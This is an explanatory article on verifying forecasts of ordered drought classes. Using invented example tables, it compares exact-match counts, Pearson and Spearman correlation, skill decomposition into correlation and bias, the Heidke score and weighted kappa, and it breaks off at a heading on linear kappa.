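# Scoring forecasts of ordered categories: weighted kappa, rank measures and correlation, with drought severity as the example

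## Drought classes, and the table from which a forecast is scored

Forecast verification measures how well forecasts match what later happened. It is simplest when the forecast is a yes or no, or a number such as a temperature. Many forecasts instead give one of several classes ordered from mild to severe. Suppose a forecaster predicts "severe" drought for a county, and the county ends the season in "extreme" drought, the next class up. Counting only exact matches makes this forecast a miss, no better than a forecast of no drought. Numbering the classes and subtracting gives an error of 1, the same as for predicting "moderate" drought where none occurred. A rancher whose federal aid depends on the class may disagree with both methods about how serious the error is.

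Statisticians and meteorologists have devised many measures for forecasts of this kind, and the measures can rank the same forecasters differently. One reason is that most of the formulas depend on an assumption, often unstated, about the distance between classes.

### The classes of the U.S. Drought Monitor

The U.S. Drought Monitor is a weekly map, published since 1999, that sorts the country into classes of dryness. *The Drought Monitor* (Svoboda, LeComte and colleagues, 2002) reports that its founders wanted a scale the public would recognise as readily as those for tornadoes and hurricanes. The drought classes run from D1 to D4. A further class, D0, marks abnormally dry places that are going into or coming out of drought, and does not count as drought. The ranges below come from the U.S. Drought Monitor's *Drought Classification*. The last column gives the matching values of the Standardized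 Precipitation Index, which expresses rainfall as a departure from the local normal, roughly in standard deviations.

| Class | Name | Percentile range | Precipitation index |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Normal or wet | above 30 | -0.49 or above |
| D0 | Abnormally dry | 20.01 to 30 | -0.5 to -0.79 |
| D1 | Moderate drought | 10.01 to 20 | -0.8 to -1.29 |
| D2 | Severe drought | 5.01 to 10 | -1.3 to -1.59 |
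| D3 | Extreme drought | 2.01 to 5 | -1.6 to -1.99 |
| D4 | Exceptional drought | 0 to 2 | -2.0 or less |

A percentile here is the share of past readings, for the same place and time of year, that were lower than the present one, so rainfall at the 5th percentile is higher than only 5% of comparable totals on record. Colorado Climate Center's *US Drought Monitor 101* (2026) reports that dryness reaches D1 about one year in 5, D2 one in 10, D3 one in 20 and D4 one in 50. Because each percentile is based on local records, the same weather can fall into very different classes in different places. An average year's rain in Alamosa, in a dry Colorado valley, would count as exceptional drought in Fort Collins.

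The map's lead author assigns the final class by judgment rather than applying a formula. *Drought Defined*, from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), describes the process. Meteorologists and climatologists from NOAA, the National Drought Mitigation Center at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, the Department of Agriculture and NASA take two-week shifts as lead author. The author starts from the previous week's map and weighs more than 100 indicators, including rainfall, soil moisture, streamflow and snowpack, and comments from over 400 local experts. The percentiles serve only as guidelines, Svoboda and colleagues wrote, and a place's class usually changes by at most one level a week.

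The indicators often conflict. In spring 2026 a volunteer observer near Hayden, Colorado, reported wetter than normal conditions while the map showed the area in severe drought. April and May had brought rain, but the winter's snowpack had been very poor and the river that irrigates the area was very low. The "observation" in drought verification is therefore an expert judgement, and a forecast error of one class may be no larger than the difference between two careful map authors. The meaning of a class also changes as the climate warms. The Colorado Climate Center notes that dryness that ranked as D3 thirty years ago might rank as only D1 or D2 today.

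### Order without distance

Numbering the classes is convenient but a little risky, because people may then do arithmetic that the classes don't support. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) gives the standard account of this risk, sorting scales by how far one can change their numbers without losing what the numbers stand for.

On a nominal scale the numbers are only labels, like those on football jerseys, and any renumbering will do so long as different things keep different numbers. An ordinal scale carries order as well. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals, where a higher number means a harder mineral and nothing more, so any renumbering $f$ that preserves the order is as good as the original. On an interval scale equal differences stand for equal amounts, as with degrees Celsius, and the only permissible changes are those of unit and zero point, $f(x) =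 ax + b$ with $a$ positive. (A ratio scale, such as length, has a true zero too.)

Drought classes are ordinal. Extreme drought (D3) is worse than severe drought (D2), which is worse than moderate drought, but nothing in the definitions makes those two steps equal. In the official ranges, D3 is narrower than D2 when measured in percentiles (3 points against 5) but wider on the precipitation index (about 0.4 against 0.3). Coding the five classes as 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 is consistent with the definitions, as is using any other increasing series.

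Stevens concluded that a mean or standard deviation computed on an ordinal scale is wrong to the extent that the scale's intervals are unequal, but he conceded that researchers routinely compute them and often learn something. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993) went further in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, arguing against using scale types to decide which calculations to allow. They cite an argument by Louis Guttman that fits forecasting well. He held that, rather than permission for a calculation, an analyst needs a loss function, which specifies how serious each kind of error is.

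If a water manager can say that mistaking extreme drought for severe drought is three times as serious as mistaking moderate drought for none, those judgements set the distances between the classes, whatever type of scale the classes form. Often nobody has made such judgements, and the formula sets the distances by default. Stevens's caution still applies in that case, because a different and equally legitimate numbering of the classes could change the score.

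### The contingency table

Forecasts are scored from a contingency table, which has a row for each class that can be forecast and a column for each class that can occur. The cell in row $i$ and column $j$ holds $n_{ij}$, the number of cases in which class $i$ was forecast and class $j$ was observed. Correct forecasts lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. When the classes are ordered, misses by one class lie right beside the diagonal and larger misses lie further out.

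The most famous table in the field has only two classes. In the spring of 1884 Sergeant J. P. Finley of the U.S. Army Signal Corps issued experimental tornado forecasts for 18 districts. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, arranged the pooled results like this:

| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
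| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

The totals at the edges of the table are the marginal frequencies, which show how often the forecaster named each class and how often each class occurred. A difference between these two sets of totals is bias. Finley forecast tornadoes 100 times and 51 occurred, so he forecast them about twice as often as they occurred. Because bias depends only on the totals, he would have had none if he had forecast 51 tornadoes and been wrong about every one.

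*Forecast verification*, a reference site from the Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research (JWGFVR), defines bias by comparing the mean forecast with the mean observation. Applying this definition to drought classes requires giving each class a number, and therefore choosing the distances between classes. Comparing the marginal frequencies, which are how often each class was forecast and how often it was observed, avoids that choice.

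The long-run frequency of each class at a place is its climatology. If the Drought Monitor followed its percentiles exactly in a stable climate, a place would spend about 80% of the time in None or D0, 10% in D1, 5% in D2, 3% in D3 and 2% in D4. The shares of the country in each class in a given week can be quite different from these long-run figures for one place. According to NOAA, more than 60% of the continental United States was in drought on May 26, 2026. *National Current Conditions*, a page on the federal site Drought.gov, gave the share for the lower 48 states as 49.5% on October 27.

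A threshold is the boundary between two adjacent classes, so $K$ classes have $K-1$ thresholds. Each threshold reduces the full table to a two-by-two table like Finley's. At the boundary between D2 and D3, for example, "yes" means D3 or worse and "no" means anything milder. The smaller table shows misses (the event occurred but was not forecast) and false alarms (the event was forecast but did not occur). JWGFVR points out that a table shows what kinds of errors a forecaster makes, but that a table with many classes is hard to condense into one number. M. H. Doolittle, a mathematician who joined the debate over Finley's forecasts in 1885, wrote that for three or more events "no single numerical expression can be a proper solution."

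### Association, agreement and skill

Forecasts are hard to score partly because "good" can mean several things. One is association, the degree to which higher forecasts go with higher observations, whether or not the classes match. For example, a bathroom scale that reads two kilograms too high gets every weight wrong but still puts a family in the right order, so its readings have a perfect association with the true weights.

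Agreement is the degree to which the two classes are the same or close. The idea comes largely from studies of human raters, where neither rater counts as the truth. In *A Model for Agreement Between Ratings on an Ordinal Scale*, Agresti (1988) analysed how two pathologists sorted the same 118 tissue slides into five ordered classes, from negative to invasive cancer. They chose the same class for 75 slides and came within one class of each other on 112. Whether that is moderate or excellent agreement depends on how much a one-class difference matters, and the same question arises with drought classes. The pathologists also differed in their marginal frequencies, with one using the second most serious class 22 times and the other 7 times. Agresti treats that difference separately from agreement on individual slides, although a large difference in the totals limits how often two raters can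 match.

Skill is accuracy relative to some reference forecast that takes no expertise, such as random guessing or always naming the commonest class. The usual form is

$$\text{skill} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{reference score}}{\text{perfect score} - \text{reference score}},$$

which is 1 for a perfect forecaster and 0 for one who does no better than the reference. Finley's forecasts were right 96.6% of the time, which sounds superb. Two months after he published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" on every occasion would have been right 98.2% of the time. Against that reference Finley's skill is negative, about -0.86. Against a forecaster who names "tornado" on 100 occasions picked at random, it is about +0.36. Both figures are correct, so a skill score means little until one knows the reference behind it.

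### Three invented forecasts

The example used to compare the measures has 100 invented cases in five classes. Class 0 is no drought or D0, and classes 1 to 4 are D1 to D4. Classes 0 to 4 occurred 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0 times respectively. These shares also serve as the climatology wherever a measure needs one. They describe a much drier place than the official percentiles imply, but with realistic shares the severe classes would hold only a handful of cases.

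Forecast A confuses class 0 with class 1 in 20 cases, 10 each way, and is right about everything else.

| Forecast A | Observed 0 | Observed 1 | Observed 2 | Observed 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast 0 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Forecast 1 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Forecast 2 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Forecast 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 100 |

Forecast B confuses class 2 with class 3 in 10 cases, 5 each way, and is otherwise right.

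| Forecast B | Observed 0 | Observed 1 | Observed 2 | Observed 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Forecast 1 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Forecast 2 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Forecast 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 100 |

Class 4 appears in neither the observations nor forecasts A and B, so the scores for A and B use only classes 0 to 3. Forecast C is always exactly one class too severe, so scoring it requires all five classes.

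| Forecast C | Observed 0 | Observed 1 | Observed 2 | Observed 3 | Observed 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forecast 1 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Forecast 2 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Forecast 3 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Forecast 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 100 |

No forecast is off by more than one class. A is right 80 times, B 90 times and C never. A and B are unbiased because their row totals equal their column totals. C is biased, with class 3 or worse forecast 30 times and observed 10 times.

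A has 10 misses and 10 false alarms at the threshold between no drought and moderate drought, and no errors at the two higher thresholds. B has no errors at the lower two thresholds, but has 5 misses and 5 false alarms at the threshold between severe and extreme drought. B makes half as many errors as A, but it misses half of the extreme droughts, while A catches them all. C has no misses and 100 false alarms across the four thresholds. Its forecasts are always one class too high, so anyone who knew this could subtract one class from each and recover every observation exactly. No such correction exists for A or B.

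## Pearson and Spearman correlation applied to class numbers

Correlation is one of the most common measures of forecast skill for quantities such as temperature, and it is easy to apply to numbered classes. *Common Verification Methods*, a chapter from a manual on scoring weather forecasts, calls a contingency table "nothing more nor less than a scatter plot for a categorical variable". Correlation measures how closely the points on such a plot follow a rising straight line.

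The usual version is Pearson's. Write $\bar f$ and $\bar o$ for the mean forecast class and the mean observed class, $s_f$ and $s_o$ for their standard deviations, and $N$ for the number of cases. Then

$$r = \frac{\sum_{i,j} n_{ij}\,(i-\bar f)(j-\bar o)}{N\, s_f\, s_o}.$$

In the invented example, the observed classes and the forecasts of A and B all have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Pearson correlation is therefore the sum of the products of the forecast and observed deviations from 1, divided by the 100 cases. Cells in row 1 or column 1 add nothing to the sum because one of the deviations is zero. For A, the other cells add 30 × 1 from class 0, 20 × 1 from class 2 and 10 × 4 from class 3. The total is 90, so the correlation is 0.90. The same calculation gives 0.95 for B.

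The formula first subtracts the mean of C's forecasts, which is 2. Each forecast is exactly as far from the forecast mean as the observation is from the observed mean, so C gets a perfect correlation of 1.00 even though none of its forecasts is correct.

### Equal steps between classes

For forecasts like A and B, whose mean and standard deviation match those of the observations, the formula simplifies to

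$$r = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}}{2 s_o^2},$$

where MSE is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between forecast class and observed class. In this example every one-class error lowers the correlation by 0.005. Confusing severe with extreme drought costs as much as confusing no drought with moderate drought, and B beats A simply because it makes 10 errors instead of 20. An error of two classes would cost four times as much as an error of one.

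These penalties depend on numbering the classes 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Changing the unit or the zero point doesn't affect the correlation, so 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 would give the same result. Any other renumbering can change it. If the classes were numbered 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8, still in the same order, C's correlation would fall from 1 to 0.99, because a forecast one class too severe would no longer always have the same numerical error.

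A high correlation can also hide a weakness in one part of the scale. B forecast severe or extreme drought in exactly the 30 cases where one or the other occurred, but within those cases its correlation is only 0.25. The overall correlation of 0.95 is high mainly because B always separates these cases from the milder ones. B would be little help to a manager who already knows that a bad drought is coming and wants to know how bad it will be.

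### Spearman correlation and average ranks

Spearman correlation replaces the class numbers with ranks, so nobody has to choose a numbering. Line up the 100 observations from mildest to most severe. The 40 cases in class 0 occupy places 1 to 40 and tie with one another, so each takes the average of those places, 20.5. The 30 cases in class 1 each take 55.5, those in class 2 take 80.5 and those in class 3 take 95.5. The forecasts get ranks in the same way, from their own totals. Spearman correlation is then Pearson's formula applied to the ranks:

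$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (R_t-\bar R)(Q_t-\bar Q)}{N\, s_R\, s_Q},$$

where $R_t$ and $Q_t$ are the ranks of the forecast and the observation in case $t$.

Textbooks often give a shortcut for the Spearman correlation, $1 - 6\sum d^2/(N^3-N)$, where $d$ is the difference between the two ranks. It is exact only when there are no ties, and with only a few classes almost every case ties with many others. For A, the shortcut gives 0.85 and the full formula gives 0.84.

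Ranks remove the need to number the classes but still put distances between them. The gaps between the average ranks are 35, 25 and 15. The gap between two adjacent classes is half the number of cases in the two classes together, so common classes lie farther apart than rare ones. Each of A's errors crosses a gap of 35 and lowers the score by about 0.008. Each of B's crosses a gap of 15 and lowers it by 0.0015. A therefore scores 0.84 and B scores 0.985, a much wider margin than Pearson's 0.90 and 0.95, although A, unlike B, catches every extreme drought. C scores 1.00 again because its 40 forecasts of class 1 are the mildest it makes, so they take the rank 20.5, as the 40 observations of class 0 do.

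The effect is far stronger with the official drought frequencies. If 100 cases are split 80, 10, 5, 3 and 2, the gaps in average rank between adjacent classes are 45, 7.5, 4 and 2.5. Moderate and exceptional drought are then 14 ranks apart, less than a third of the gap between no drought and moderate drought. When forecast and observed totals match, squared differences in rank determine the score, so it would penalize calling an exceptional drought moderate about a tenth as much as calling a moderate drought no drought, which few water managers would choose.

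Spacing the classes by average rank has some merit, because the average rank is close to the midpoint of the class on the percentile scale, which the Drought Monitor uses to define its classes. Spearman correlation suits a user who measures severity by rarity alone, so that a fall from the 20th percentile to the 10th counts as much as one from the 15th to the 5th. But the ranks come from the sample, so the distance between the same two classes would differ between a wet decade and a dry one.

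### Splitting skill into correlation and bias

To see what C's perfect correlation leaves out, compare it with a skill score based on squared error. The reference is a forecaster who gives the climatological mean every time, here class 1, whose mean squared error is the variance of the observations, $s_o^2$. The skill score is

$$SS = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}}{s_o^2}.$$

Murphy and Epstein (1989), in *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification*, split a score of this kind into a correlation and several kinds of bias. One of their terms allows for a difference between the long-run climatology and the mean of the sample. In the example the two are the same, which leaves three terms:

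$$SS = r^2 - \left(r - \frac{s_f}{s_o}\right)^2 - \left(\frac{\bar f-\bar o}{s_o}\right)^2.$$

The formula follows from writing the mean squared error as $(\bar f-\bar o)^2 + s_f^2 + s_o^2 - 2 r s_f s_o$, dividing by $s_o^2$, subtracting the result from 1 and completing the square. The software package climpred, which scores climate forecasts, computes the skill score from the same quantities and cites an earlier paper by Murphy, from 1988, for the method.

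The last term is the unconditional bias, the gap between the mean forecast and the mean observation. The middle term is the conditional bias, an error that changes with the forecast issued. A straight line fitted to predict the observed class from the forecast class has slope $r s_o/s_f$, and the conditional bias is zero when this slope is 1. This requires $s_f = r s_o$, so a forecaster with imperfect knowledge has to make forecasts that vary less than the observations. Neither A nor B does this, so both have a small conditional bias, although their marginal frequencies show no bias.

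| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matches out of 100 | 80 | 90 | 0 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.84 | 0.985 | 1.00 |
| Squared Pearson correlation | 0.81 | 0.9025 | 1.00 |
| Loss from conditional bias | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0 |
| Loss from unconditional bias | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Skill against the climatological mean | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0 |

C has the highest correlation but no skill, because its mean squared error of 1 is the same as that of always forecasting "moderate drought". The constant forecast would at least be right in 30 cases. C's skill is exactly zero because an error of one class happens to equal the standard deviation of the observations. If the observed classes varied less, the same error would give negative skill.

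Murphy and Epstein concluded that the squared correlation measures potential skill rather than actual skill. They applied the decomposition to a small sample of a U.S. weather model's 1- to 10-day forecasts of geopotential height, which shows the pattern of high and low pressure aloft. After about four days, actual skill fell well below potential skill, mainly because of conditional bias. The model kept producing weather features at a strength that its ability to predict them no longer justified. For example, at a correlation of 0.5, forecasts that vary as much as the observations have a potential skill of 0.25 and a conditional-bias loss of 0.25, leaving no actual skill.

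Murphy (1995), in *The coefficients of correlation and determination as measures of performance*, again decomposed measures of squared error to examine what correlation measures and what it leaves out. In the formula above, $r$ measures the strength of the linear association and leaves out both kinds of bias. The coefficient of determination, $r^2$, also leaves out the sign, so a forecaster who got every case backwards could score 1. Murphy judged that neither coefficient is enough for firm conclusions about how good a forecaster is or which of two is better.

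### Translating between correlation, RMSE and the Heidke score

Researchers report results in different measures, which makes studies hard to compare. In 1992 the climate forecaster Anthony Barnston worked out how correlation, the root-mean-square error (RMSE, the square root of the mean squared error) and the Heidke score correspond. The Heidke score is a skill score based on the share of exact matches. Its reference is a set of random forecasts that name each class as often as the real forecaster did, so Finley's +0.36 is a Heidke score.

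Barnston used Monte Carlo simulation, which generates large numbers of random cases, according to Juras and Pasarić (2006), in *Application of tetrachoric and polychoric correlation coefficients to forecast verification*. For two equally common classes an exact formula does the same job. It assumes that the classes come from dividing two continuous variables, forecast and observation, that follow a joint normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The correlation between those variables is then

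$$r = \sin\left(\frac{\pi}{2} H\right),$$

where $H$ is the Heidke score. (Estimating such a hidden correlation from a table with more classes gives the polychoric correlation, which belongs with the measures based on order.) If the forecasts also have the same mean and standard deviation as the observations, their RMSE is $s_o\sqrt{2(1-r)}$. These formulas give the following equivalents.

| Correlation | Forecasts in the right half | Heidke score, two equal classes | RMSE divided by $s_o$ |
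|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 1.41 |
| 0.3 | 60% | 0.19 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 70% | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 86% | 0.71 | 0.45 |

An RMSE of 1.00 in the last column is the error from always forecasting the mean. Guesses unrelated to the outcome have an RMSE 41% higher, a figure that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) also gives for forecasts that have lost all skill. Forecasts with a correlation of 0.5 put two out of three cases in the correct half, but their RMSE only equals that of the constant forecast.

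The values in the Heidke column depend on the number of classes, which Juras and Pasarić count among the common defects of such scores. With three equally common classes, a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to a Heidke score of only about 0.24. Adding classes lowers the score, even when the underlying forecasts are no worse, because there are more boundaries for a forecast to fall on the wrong side of. At this correlation, about 55% of cases in each outer class get the right forecast, but only 38% of those in the middle class do, where guessing would get 33%. *Forecasts of "normal"* (Mason, Ferro and Landman, 2020) shows that the middle class stays close to the guessing rate unless the correlation is very strong.

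Barnston then proposed a revised Heidke score, one of the equitable scores. These conversions hold for forecasts without bias, so they don't apply to Forecast C, whose correlation is 1.00 but whose Heidke score is -0.25.

### The case for potential skill

Correlation ignores bias, which can be a reason to use it. Bias is often the easiest fault to correct, because anyone with a record of past forecasts can measure it and subtract it. Predicting which seasons will be drier than others is much harder, and no later adjustment can add that skill to a forecast that lacks it. A water agency free to correct its forecasts should therefore choose C over A and B.

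Siegert, Bellprat and colleagues (2017) make this argument exact in *Detecting Improvements in Forecast Correlation Skill*. They fit the straight line that best predicts the observations from a set of forecasts, then use the line's values as corrected forecasts. The skill of the corrected forecasts against the climatological mean equals $r^2$. Correlation therefore shows how well a forecasting system could perform after the best linear correction, which may be what a developer wants to know when comparing two uncorrected versions of a model.

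Mason and colleagues provide some support for using correlation. Correlation alone determines the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and several other scores for yes-or-no forecasts when forecasts and observations are jointly normal, forecasts are unbiased and the event happens half the time. All of these scores improve as the correlation rises, so in that setting they rank forecasters in the same order as correlation does.

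Weather centres still rely on this reasoning. They usually use the anomaly correlation, which first subtracts the climatological value from both forecast and observation, so that a forecaster gets no credit for knowing that summer is warmer than winter. *Performance Evaluation of GraphCast for Medium-Range Weather Forecasting over Brazil* (2026), a test of a machine-learning weather model, explains that the measure is useful because it shows whether a model puts weather systems in the right place, even if the model systematically misjudges their strength. The study reports that ECMWF considers forecasts with a correlation below 0.60 to have no practical value. If the forecasts vary as much as the observations and have no mean bias, a correlation of 0.60 means a potential skill of 0.36 and an actual skill of 0.20.

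### When the defence fails

The argument depends on somebody correcting the forecast before anybody uses it. Drought classes often go straight to people who act on them as issued. If an aid programme started payments at extreme drought, C would trigger them in 30 cases when only 10 qualified, despite its perfect correlation. *Common Verification Methods* has a similar example with 701 temperature forecasts from Atlantic Canada. Lowering every forecast by 10 degrees would have caught all but one of the extreme cold readings that the forecasts missed. It would also have caused many more false alarms, and it would not have changed the correlation.

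A correction also requires a stable bias. According to the manual, corrections are reasonable for numerical models, which handle every case in the same way, as long as recent changes to the model haven't altered the bias. It advises against applying a weather station's average bias to individual forecasters, because each has their own. With drought, the meaning of the classes also shifts as the climate warms, so a correction learned from old cases may not suit new ones.

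Correlations estimated from a short record are uncertain. Siegert and colleagues compared two versions of a seasonal model on summer temperatures in central Europe over 17 years. The correlations were 0.56 and 0.80, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from -0.05 to 0.65. They suggest using about 40 years of past forecasts for such comparisons. A correction fitted to a short record is uncertain for the same reason. Its skill is $r^2$ on the cases used to fit it, and will usually be lower on new cases.

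Classes raise two problems that matter less for temperatures. The best linear correction changes A's classes 0, 1, 2 and 3 to 0.1, 1.0, 1.9 and 2.8. This raises A's skill from 0.80 to 0.81, but the new values aren't classes, and rounding them to the nearest class restores the original forecasts and skill.

The other problem occurs at the top of the scale. C is fully correctable only because no exceptional drought occurred. A forecaster who is always one class too severe calls extreme droughts "exceptional", and must call exceptional droughts the same because there is no higher class. No correction can then separate the two. If exceptional droughts were rare, the correlation would hardly fall, even though the forecasts would no longer distinguish the two most severe classes.

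One remedy is to publish the components of squared-error skill alongside the correlation. A standard for verifying long-range forecasts, available on a Met Office site, calls for forecasting centres to provide everything needed to reconstruct that decomposition, together with the mean squared errors of the forecasts and of climatology. Anyone who needs a single number can use quadratic kappa, which is in effect a correlation with a penalty for bias.

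## Weighted kappa

Quadratic kappa comes from psychology. In 1960 Jacob Cohen published a measure of how well two people agree when they sort the same cases into classes. In 1968 he extended it so that serious disagreements could count for more than slight ones. Quadratic kappa is one version of that extension.

### Cohen's kappa and the Heidke score

Two people who sort at random will still agree now and then. Cohen's kappa allows for this by comparing the actual share of matches, $p_o$, with the share expected by chance, $p_e$:

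$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_i p_i\, q_i.$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of forecasts that name class $i$, and $q_i$ is the share of observations in that class. The chance agreement $p_e$ is the share of forecasts that would match the observations, on average, if the forecasts were shuffled at random among the cases. Shuffling leaves the marginal frequencies $p_i$ and $q_i$ unchanged.

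The Heidke score uses the shuffled forecasts as its random reference, so it is the same number as Cohen's kappa. JWGFVR lists the two as one measure. The meteorological version is much older. Paul Heidke published it in 1926, and Doolittle had proposed the two-class form in 1888, after the debate over Finley's tornado forecasts. Most of what medical statisticians have learned about kappa therefore also applies to weather forecasts.

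Forecasts A and B predict each class as often as it occurs, so the share of matches expected by chance is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30 for both. A matches in 80% of cases and has a kappa of 0.50/0.70, or 0.71. B matches in 90% and has a kappa of 0.86. C never matches, but its shuffled forecasts would match 20% of the time, so its kappa is -0.20/0.80, or -0.25.

### Penalties for larger disagreements

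Cohen's kappa treats all mismatches alike. Weighted kappa gives each combination of classes a disagreement weight $w_{ij}$, the penalty for forecasting class $i$ when class $j$ occurs. Exact matches normally have a penalty of zero. The measure is one minus the ratio of the average penalty observed to the average penalty expected by chance:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, n_{ij}/N}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, p_i\, q_j}.$$

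Only the relative sizes of the penalties matter, since doubling them all doubles both sums. A penalty of 1 for every mismatch gives Cohen's original kappa. Linear kappa uses the difference between the two classes, $|i-j|$, and quadratic kappa uses its square, $(i-j)^2$. Linear kappa therefore penalizes an error of three classes three times as much as an error of one class, and quadratic kappa penalizes it nine times as much.

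Every forecast in Forecast C is wrong by exactly one class, so the average observed penalty is 1 under all three versions. The expected penalty is the average penalty if forecasts were paired with observations at random. Classes 0, 1, 2 and 3 contain 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the observations, so a forecast of class 1, for example, would be off by an average of 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.8 classes.

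| Class C forecasts | Share of forecasts | Chance of a mismatch | Mean difference | Mean squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 10.0 |
| Average over all forecasts | | 0.80 | 1.38 | 3.00 |

The bottom row gives the expected penalties. Unweighted kappa is 1 - 1/0.80 = -0.25, linear kappa is 1 - 1/1.38 = 0.28 and quadratic kappa is 1 - 1/3 = 0.67. The same forecasts are therefore worse than chance, a little better than chance or apparently quite good, depending on the penalties. C's own errors contribute the same amount each time, but the expected penalty changes because random forecasts often miss by two, three or four classes, and squaring makes the penalties for those misses very large.

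| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted kappa (Heidke score) | 0.71 | 0.86 | -0.25 |
| Linear kappa | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.28 |
| Quadratic kappa | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

All three kappas rank B first and C last, but Pearson correlation ranks C first. Quadratic kappa equals Pearson correlation for A and also for B.

### Quadratic kappa and correlation

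The match follows from the algebra of squared differences. Write $s_{fo}$ for the covariance of forecasts and observations, which is $r s_f s_o$. The average squared difference between them is then

$$(\bar f-\bar o)^2 + s_f^2 + s_o^2 - 2s_{fo}.$$

Shuffling the forecasts leaves their mean and standard deviation alone but makes the covariance zero on average. The expected penalty is therefore the same expression without its last term. Putting the observed penalty over the expected one and subtracting from 1 leaves

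$$\kappa_q = \frac{2 s_{fo}}{s_f^2 + s_o^2 + (\bar f - \bar o)^2}.$$

C has a covariance of 1, two variances of 1 and a difference in means of 1, so its quadratic kappa is 2/3, as before. (Some authors multiply the squared difference in means by $N/(N-1)$. The factor appears when the variances and covariance divide by $N-1$ instead of $N$.)

Since the covariance is $r s_f s_o$, quadratic kappa is Pearson's correlation multiplied by

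$$\frac{2 s_f s_o}{s_f^2 + s_o^2 + (\bar f - \bar o)^2}.$$

This factor is 1 when the forecasts and observations have the same mean and standard deviation, and smaller otherwise. Cohen pointed out in 1968 that quadratic kappa equals the correlation when one rater uses each class as often as the other does. Warrens (2014), in *Corrected Zegers-ten Berge Coefficients Are Special Cases of Cohen's Weighted Kappa*, quotes Cohen's further remark that a methodologist working far from correlation will often "turn a corner and find it confronting him".

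Quadratic kappa therefore still assumes equal steps between classes. It uses the same class numbers and squared penalties as Pearson's correlation, and also penalizes bias. The ranking of the two forecasters depends on the numbering. If the classes were numbered 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 instead of 0 to 4, A would score 0.93 and B only 0.87, because confusing severe with extreme drought would then carry four times the penalty of confusing no drought with moderate drought.

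Quadratic kappa also penalizes bias fairly mildly. C's bias removed all its skill against the climatological mean but only a third of its quadratic kappa. The squared difference in means is part of both the observed penalty and the chance penalty, so a biased forecaster is compared with a weaker reference. On a scale with more classes, a forecaster who was always two classes too severe would still have a quadratic kappa of 0.33, despite a skill of -3. Quadratic kappa has the same sign as the correlation, so no bias can make it negative if higher forecasts tend to go with higher observations.

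### The intraclass correlation

Quadratic weights became popular largely because Joseph Fleiss and Cohen showed in 1973 that, with a large enough sample, quadratic kappa equals an intraclass correlation. This correlation measures reliability as the share of all variation in the scores that comes from real differences between the cases, rather than from differences between the raters or random error. In 2004, Schuster worked out how quadratic kappa relates to means, variances and covariance. According to Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2024), in *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability of multi-observer ordinal data*, the match between quadratic kappa and the intraclass correlation is close enough to use with more than about 20 cases.

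In C's table, real differences between the cases have a variance of 1. The constant gap between forecast and observation adds 0.5, and there is no random error. The intraclass correlation is 1/1.5, or 0.67 again. A has no constant gap, and its random errors account for a tenth of the variation, so its intraclass correlation is 0.90.

There are several intraclass correlations, and some ignore a difference in means. One common version that does so is $2s_{fo}/(s_f^2+s_o^2)$, which is 1.00 for C. For positively correlated forecasts, it is at least quadratic kappa and at most Pearson's correlation. Anyone who reports an intraclass correlation for a biased forecast therefore needs to say which version they used.

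Vanbelle and colleagues are wary of this interpretation for ordered classes. It relies on a model in which the distances between classes are meaningful and errors are equally likely in either direction. Errors can't be symmetric at the ends of a scale. For example, a wrong forecast for a place with no drought can only be too severe. Warrens finds it odd that the variance argument alone made quadratic weights the standard choice, because other weighted kappas correspond exactly to intraclass correlations, even in small samples.

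### Linear kappa as an average over thresholds

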